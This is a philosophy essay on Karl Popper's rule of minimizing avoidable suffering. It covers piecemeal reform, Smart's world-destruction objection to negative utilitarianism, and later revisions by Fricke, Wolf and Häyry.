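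This is a strong argument against imposing an ideal society, but a weaker one against utilitarianism. A utilitarian can try to maximize happiness by reforming one law at a time, without a blueprint for society, and can agree with Mill that people are generally happier when they choose their own way of life.

A dictator can also claim to be fighting suffering. The Marxists in note 6 make the same claim when they defend violent revolution. A ruler could declare hunger the most urgent evil and imprison his critics for delaying its relief.

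Popper was slow to recognize such a case. According to The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement*, he at first commended Stalin in the book for "bold and often successful experiments in social engineering", but corrected this in later editions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that when he wrote the book he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, and that the collectivization of Soviet agriculture led to some ten million deaths. Popper did not yet know the full extent of this, but his misjudgment suggests that his distinction is hard to apply from a distance, especially when a government controls the news.

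In the 1962 text, Popper still describes Lenin's New Economic Policy, which brought back money and markets after an economic collapse, as "a kind of piecemeal engineering". So dictators can reform piecemeal and appeal to the rule about minimizing suffering. The freedom to complain and Popper's separate principle of fighting tyranny stand in their way. Democracies may also have difficulty with complaints. Shearmur (2023) objects that Popper expects criticism of public policy from anyone, although it is unclear what institutions make this possible.

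### Sacrificing one generation for another

Utopian plans usually ask people to suffer now for the sake of later generations. Popper rejects this in the Brussels address. He says all generations are transient and have an equal right to consideration, and no amount of promised happiness justifies using the misery of one as a means to the happiness of another. If it did, the next generation would also have to suffer for the one after it.

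Popper discusses the problem more carefully in note 6 to chapter 9, which is about whether good ends justify bad means. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a revolution would cause 100 units of suffering now and prevent 30 units in each of the next five generations, or 150 in all.

Popper first asks whether the revolution will bring the intended benefit. The suffering comes at once and is nearly certain, while the benefit is remote. If the chance of success is one half, the expected benefit halves to 75 units, which is less than the suffering the revolution causes. Popper thinks we have a moral duty to be sceptical about our own theories of cause and effect, especially when the immediate result of acting on them is an evil.

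Popper then argues that even if the prediction is right, we would still have to ask whether some other means could achieve as much with less harm. He also points out that what people call the "end" is rarely the final outcome. A new weapon that wins a war still exists afterwards and may cause new trouble, so we should compare the total foreseeable results of each course of action.

But if the revolution is certain to work and no other way would achieve the same result with less suffering, it reduces total suffering by 50 units, so "minimize suffering" seems to support it. But Popper asks whether we can condemn one generation to suffer for later ones, and says there is a great difference between sacrificing oneself and sacrificing others. His objection cannot be derived from the short formula. It fits the long one better, which includes the words "for all" and a request to share unavoidable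 suffering equally, but it is really a point about justice.

Popper cannot have meant to forbid every sacrifice by the living, such as paying taxes for a flood barrier that will protect people not yet born. He allows in chapter 9 that a "fairly concrete and realizable end" may justify temporary measures that a distant ideal could not, and a flood barrier seems to be such an end. He is less clear about people in the far future. He gives all generations an equal right to consideration but says that our immediate duties are to the present one and the next. Perhaps he thought we know too little about what later generations will need. But we can be fairly sure they will not want poisoned land, so this would be a poor excuse for leaving it to them.

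### Accepting the rule without the method

Popper's rule of minimizing avoidable suffering is logically independent of his piecemeal method of reform. The web essay *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* accepts the aim of reducing suffering but concludes that the method is inadequate. It argues that only a global bioengineering project could eradicate suffering throughout the living world, and that this would require the "utopian" planning that Popper abhorred. Popper's word "avoidable" does not exclude such a project if the technology would work. To oppose it, he would have to argue that we do not know enough to attempt it, or that it would require too much power.

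A reformer can also use piecemeal engineering without following the rule of minimizing avoidable suffering. For example, a town could open its library in the evenings for three months, ask readers whether they enjoyed it, and keep or drop the change. This reform would aim to increase happiness, but it would not be Utopian.

The remaining link between reducing suffering and reform by trial and error is practical. People in distress have a reason to complain, so a reformer who tries to reduce suffering is likely to find out when he has failed, whereas people who are doing well but could be happier may never notice what they missed. Suffering is therefore a convenient target, but surveys could make happiness a workable one too.

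### Reforms that work only together

Alexander agrees that nobody can plan a perfect society but thinks Popper offers a false choice between reforming single institutions and rebuilding everything. Some problems are intertwined, so solving one makes another better or worse. A reformer should deal with these as a group, which Alexander calls "multifaceted social engineering".

Suppose a country keeps its mental patients in bad asylums, which cause 100 units of suffering. If it closes the asylums without opening local clinics, suffering rises to 120 because many patients end up on the street. If it opens clinics but keeps the asylums, suffering rises to 105 because few patients can use the clinics and the money comes out of other care. If it makes both changes together, suffering falls to 60. A reformer who tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help will reject each change.

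Alexander makes the point with a metaphor from evolutionary biology, in which every possible society is a place in a mountain range and better societies are higher up. Someone who only walks uphill will stop on the nearest peak, which may be a low one. To reach a higher peak, they have to go down first. Alexander's historical examples are Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War.

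These examples do not count heavily against Popper. Alexander admits that neither leader tried to reconstruct all of society at once. Attlee's best-known reforms included a health service and national insurance, which are close to Popper's examples of piecemeal engineering. Popper's note about boldness also allows for complicated reforms where we have enough experience. A government could close one asylum, open clinics in the same district, and see what happens before going further.

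The harder issue is whether to accept reforms that may make things worse for a time. Alexander does, if the expected benefit is great enough. Popper would ask how anyone knows that the benefit will come, and who will suffer in the meantime. Alexander partly supports him on the first question. Popper says we "cannot possess" the knowledge for large-scale planning because we lack experience of it. Alexander replies that we might gain that experience by trying, but adds that the Soviet Union did try, with enormous effort, and that its failure gives us good reason to think Popper was right.

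On the second question, Popper's view of temporary measures allows a short descent towards a definite goal, so the disagreement is partly about how long and deep the descent may be. But Alexander is right that chapter 9 makes the choice look simpler than it is. Popper says that we learn most by altering "one social institution at a time", but doing so in a case like the asylums would teach us the wrong lesson.

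### The rule in the debate about lockdowns

The historian Muriel Blaive used Popper's rule in an argument about the Covid pandemic. Her chapter *Collateral damage, censorship, and hubris*, in *Pandemic Power* (2025), opens with a quotation from the chapter 9 note that includes the outweighing claim and the long formula. Blaive accuses many Westerners, including the authorities, of panicking and showing a remarkable disregard for what people in the developing world were going through.

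Popper's asymmetry between suffering and happiness cannot settle the dispute over lockdowns, because most of what was at stake on both sides was suffering. Governments imposed lockdowns to prevent illness and death, and their critics point to hunger, lost income and isolation. Judging which policy would have caused less suffering requires estimating how many people would have died or gone hungry under each, and people who accept Popper's rule can disagree about those estimates as much as anyone.

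The rest of the formula is more useful to Blaive. "For all" has no exception for foreigners, so a government that counted only the suffering of its own citizens did not apply Popper's rule. Popper also says that people should share unavoidable suffering as equally as possible, and his example is hunger during a food shortage. If lockdowns in rich countries shifted suffering onto poorer ones, the rule gives a reason to compensate them, even if the lockdowns prevented more deaths than they caused.

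## Whether Popper was a negative utilitarian

In his long formula, Popper calls for fairness between people as well as less suffering. Philosophers nevertheless usually discuss it under the name "negative utilitarianism", the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering, however much happiness is lost. Whether Popper held this view depends partly on how strictly one defines it.

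### Where the name came from

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper introduced a concept he "dubbed" negative utilitarianism. The web essay *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* also credits him with the term and cites the chapter 5 note. But Popper does not use the term in that note or in the chapter 9 note.

The earliest known use of the term "negative utilitarianism" in print seems to be in R. N. (Ninian) Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism*, a two-page paper published in *Mind* in 1958. Smart begins by reporting that Popper has proposed a negative version of the utilitarian principle, then replies to "negative utilitarianism (hereafter called NU for short)". Toby Ord credits him with naming the principle. But Smart introduces only the abbreviation and does not claim to have invented the phrase, so philosophers may already have been using the phrase in conversation.

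Popper once called a proposal of his "modified Utilitarianism". In a 1948 address to a congress of philosophers in Amsterdam, which he reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he proposed making the fight against avoidable misery "a recognized aim of public policy" and leaving the increase of happiness mainly to private initiative. The name appears in the English text that the blogger icarus5000 reprinted in *통치자의 과제와 철학자의 과제*. So Popper was willing to present his rule as an amendment to utilitarianism, and he let the phrase stand five years after Smart's paper. But his proposal concerned one aim of governments, not the test for every act that a negative utilitarian needs.

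### A ruler with a painless weapon

Smart's paper contains the best-known argument against negative utilitarianism, the world-destruction objection:

1. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.
2. The people now alive are certain to suffer to some extent before they die naturally.
3. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering and cause none, so it is bound to reduce the total.
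4. If the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon.
5. Using it would be wicked, so negative utilitarianism must be false.

The argument holds even if life is mostly happy. If the future held a billion hours of joy and one toothache, the ruler would still have to use the weapon. An ordinary utilitarian can object that this would destroy a great deal of happiness, but a negative utilitarian can't, because negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight.

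Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, points out that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published the objection in 1955, before Smart's paper. Hedenius raised it against his own theory, on which no amount of good can make up for certain evils, and not against Popper.

Smart extends the argument to killing individuals. If only suffering counts, painless killing benefits the victim, who would otherwise have had more toothache and illness. Smart considers three ways it might harm other people. They might grieve, but he says grieving out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational. A family might lose its breadwinner, and society might become chaotic if anyone could kill, but he thinks controlled killing would avoid both problems, and imagines the state issuing licences. He adds that even a somewhat painful method could be justified, because a man's future pains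 usually far outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back".

This part of the argument is weaker. Irrational grief hurts as much as any other grief, so a negative utilitarian has to count it, and people who knew that officials were licensing killings would probably be terrified. A negative utilitarian can therefore usually oppose murder, although for the odd reason that it upsets the survivors. The ruler's weapon leaves no survivors, so a negative utilitarian can't oppose its use on these grounds.

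### Smart's admission and his two answers

Smart admits that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, because Popper has two other principles, tolerance and the fight against tyranny. Someone who blew up the world for its own good would presumably be intolerant or tyrannical. Smart gives two answers to this objection.

His first answer is that these principles can be justified by their effects. For example, even a benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run, so anyone who wants to minimize suffering should normally resist it. The ruler with the weapon is an exception, because if he uses it, no one will be left to suffer later.

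The third principle partly supports this answer, since Popper describes the fight against tyranny as a way to safeguard the other principles. But one of those is tolerance, which he does not derive from anything. Tolerance includes respect for other people's moral decisions, all of which a ruler who kills everyone has overridden.

Smart's brother, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, drew a different conclusion from the same example. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he finds it hard to see how the two principles could follow from negative utilitarianism, because a negative utilitarian would have to approve of the tyrant. He concludes that Popper is probably not a utilitarian at all. If Popper meant the principles as more than rules of thumb, his conclusion is the better inference. Rules of thumb would not apply in the ruler's case, and Popper does not suggest that his principles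 have such exceptions.

Ninian Smart's second answer is that if the three principles do conflict, anyone who takes negative utilitarianism seriously should let it override the other two. That is true of a negative utilitarian, but Smart assumes that Popper was one. Someone who holds three unranked principles doesn't have to give the second priority. But Popper gives no reason to give the first priority either, which is a gap in his position.

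### The evidence in the notes

The best evidence for calling Popper a negative utilitarian is his statement that all moral urgency is based on the urgency of suffering. If he meant it literally, resisting a tyrant is urgent because of the suffering the tyrant causes, and Ninian Smart is right to treat minimizing suffering as the fundamental principle. Popper also proposes to "replace" the utilitarian formula, which Bentham used to test every law, so one might expect the new formula to have the same use. And his claim that pleasure cannot outweigh pain removes the usual reason for not destroying a world in which most people are happy.

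Urgency is different from moral obligation. A man who owes his neighbour money should save a drowning child before he repays it, but he still owes the money. Popper could hold that suffering makes a problem urgent without holding that only suffering makes acts right or wrong. He also says explicitly that the formula is not the only fundamental principle of public policy.

The word "avoidable" gives him less protection than one might expect, because the ruler with the weapon can prevent all future human suffering.

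Popper's description of suffering as an appeal for help is a better defence. If the rule is meant to answer such appeals, the ruler who uses the weapon has misunderstood it. Popper's view might support helping someone in hopeless agony to die if he asks, but it would not support killing everyone else.

Popper's political views also count against the label. He would not allow one generation to suffer for later ones merely because this lowered total suffering. Shearmur, who worked as Popper's assistant in the 1970s, emphasizes that Popper shared Kant's view of every individual as an end in himself and thought the state should protect each citizen's freedom. Shearmur notes that protecting freedom may conflict with minimizing suffering and that Popper does not explain how to combine the two. Shearmur would give priority to freedom because of the Kantian element in Popper's ethics, but Popper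 does not state this solution himself.

Shearmur also asks how much such a rule would require of private citizens. He imagines people who spend a pay rise on a bicycle for a nephew or on recordings of Beethoven's symphonies. A strict negative utilitarian would object if the money could prevent more suffering elsewhere, and Shearmur thinks such a theory makes everyday life absurd. Popper can avoid the problem if his formula only guides governments. Shearmur replies that governments would still have to take money from people who already have moral plans for it. This is a fair challenge to Popper's politics, but it applies to most public spending and does not make him a negative utilitarian.

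Knutsson defines negative utilitarianism as the theory whose only prescription is to minimize suffering or negative well-being. Popper was not a negative utilitarian in this sense. Other philosophers also use the name for weaker views that count both suffering and happiness but give suffering more weight. These views are closer to Popper's rule, though they still leave out tolerance and the fight against tyranny.

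### Sharing hunger in a food shortage

Popper's rule differs from plain minimizing even without the other two principles, because he also wants people to share unavoidable suffering equally. Suppose a government has to choose between plans A and B for feeding three people during a food shortage, with these units of suffering:

| Plan | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
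| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

A negative utilitarian chooses A because its total is lower. Popper's request for equal shares favours B, but B includes two units of avoidable suffering, and he does not say whether a government should accept them for the sake of equality. In the chapter 9 note, he introduces the request with "and further", which may mean that reducing the total comes first, or may simply introduce a second demand.

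Now suppose the choice is between A and C. Their totals are the same, so a negative utilitarian has no reason to prefer either. Popper would choose C, even if equality only breaks ties. His formula therefore contains a concern for distribution that negative utilitarianism lacks.

This concern does not help against the world-destruction objection, however, since the weapon would leave everyone with an equal share of nothing.

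### Replies by Acton, Watkins and J. J. C. Smart

H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins discussed negative utilitarianism in a 1963 symposium. Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, called himself a sort of negative utilitarian. But both men rejected the version that Ninian Smart had "extracted" from Popper, as J. J. C. Smart put it in his 1989 paper *Negative Utilitarianism*.

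Acton replied that eliminating suffering is different from reducing it, or from reaching the least amount of avoidable suffering for all. J. J. C. Smart answered that elimination is the most complete reduction possible, and compared Acton to someone who says that zero is not a number. Smart is right about the arithmetic, but Acton has a point about how people normally understand such instructions. If a hospital tells a nurse to minimize pain on the ward, she knows that this does not include killing the patients. Popper's formula is easy to read the same way when it is advice to governments with citizens to look after. A philosopher who offers it as a complete test of right and wrong would have to state that it does not permit killing people to end their suffering.

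Watkins argued that life might evolve again after the destruction and bring even more pain than before. To prevent this, the ruler would have to destroy the possibility of life, which Watkins hoped was beyond human power. J. J. C. Smart replied that higher forms of life may have depended on many lucky accidents, and that the ruler could at least secure hundreds of millions of years without pain. Watkins's reply also doesn't address the moral question, because it gives the ruler a reason to doubt that the weapon will work, while most people would think it wrong to use the weapon even if it were certain to work.

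In his 1989 paper, J. J. C. Smart appeals to the principle of charity, by which readers should prefer an interpretation that makes an author's views sensible. He thinks we should therefore not read Popper as a negative utilitarian in the sense Smart's brother used. He writes that a negative utilitarian who also had two other fundamental principles would have been "a singularly muddle headed one". This argument is persuasive for the chapter 5 note, where the other principles stand next to the formula. It is less persuasive for the chapter 9 note, whose sentence about pleasure and pain is extreme on any reading.

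Popper does not seem to have answered Ninian Smart in print. His fourth edition, which appeared four years after Smart's paper, keeps the same formula and does not mention the objection. He may have thought that his other principles already dealt with it, but he could have said in one sentence that nobody may kill people to spare them future pain.

### The same objection to ordinary utilitarianism

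People who raise the world-destruction objection often prefer ordinary utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that the objection is not a good reason for this preference, because ordinary utilitarianism faces a parallel objection. He takes the parallel objection from Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place.

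The objection is stronger if the newcomers would be happier. Suppose the future of everyone now alive contains 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, or 60 net. A ruler could kill them all painlessly and create a larger population with 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, or 200 net. If he has no better option, a utilitarian has to tell him to do so. A negative utilitarian would reject the exchange because suffering rises from 40 to 100, but would prefer killing everyone and creating nobody.

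A utilitarian may reply that nobody is likely to face such a choice, or that people do more good if they are firmly disposed not to kill. Knutsson points out that negative utilitarians can say the same. He also finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create happiness, because it resembles familiar cases such as putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit murder. The comparison with the murderer is weak, since the ruler's victims threaten nobody and most of them want to live.

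Knutsson's main argument is sound, but it only removes one reason for preferring ordinary utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. Someone who finds both rulers monstrous can still reject both theories. Popper is in a better position here than either kind of utilitarian, because his principle of tolerance gives him grounds to condemn both rulers.

### Later versions of the idea

Later philosophers have mostly treated Popper's remarks as a starting point for theories of their own. Fricke says that Popper was not a utilitarian, but asks whether a utilitarian could use his formula. The mildest version of the formula holds only that removing misery is usually more effective than creating happiness. J. J. C. Smart accepted this as a rule of thumb in 1973, and remarked that Bentham and Mill might disagree about poetry but would both prefer an occasional visit to the dentist to chronic toothache.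 Fricke points out that an ordinary utilitarian can agree with all of this.

Fricke also tries a version in which a person's own happiness can make up for that person's suffering, but other people's happiness cannot. He compares three possible worlds with the same two people in them:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's happiness and suffering | 2 and 5 | 4 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
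| Second person's happiness and suffering | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| Happiness minus suffering | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total suffering | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Suffering left after each person's own happiness | 3 | 2 | 4 |

A utilitarian prefers World 3, and a strict negative utilitarian prefers World 1. Fricke's version favours World 2, where the first person suffers more than in World 1 but gains more than enough happiness to outweigh the added suffering. World 3 could make the second person happier, but only by making the first person worse off. Fricke's version keeps Popper's objection to trading one man's pain for another man's pleasure but drops the claim that pleasure can never outweigh pain.

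It also means that nobody has to kill people whose lives are good overall to save them from toothache. But Fricke admits it would still require killing happy people if there were no other way to prevent someone else's uncompensated suffering. If one person faced a life not worth living and the ruler had no gentler way to prevent it, he would again have a duty to use the weapon. Fricke concludes that none of the versions based on pleasure and pain is satisfactory, but thinks two based on people's preferences deserve further study.

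Other philosophers have changed the theory to avoid the objection. Clark Wolf argued in 1996 that choices about population should aim to minimize suffering and deprivation. He suggested combining this aim with a theory of rights, so that officials have no right to decide whether other people should live or die. In *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), Matti Häyry replaces pleasure and pain with needs, of which the need not to suffer is only one. According to the reply *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, this change is expected to prevent anyone from deriving a recommendation to end the lives of people who suffer.

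Both changes bring the theory closer to Popper's three principles, since they protect people on grounds other than the total amount of suffering. Wolf's protection is more explicit because using the weapon would directly violate a right not to be killed, whereas Popper's readers have to infer the prohibition from tolerance and the fight against tyranny.
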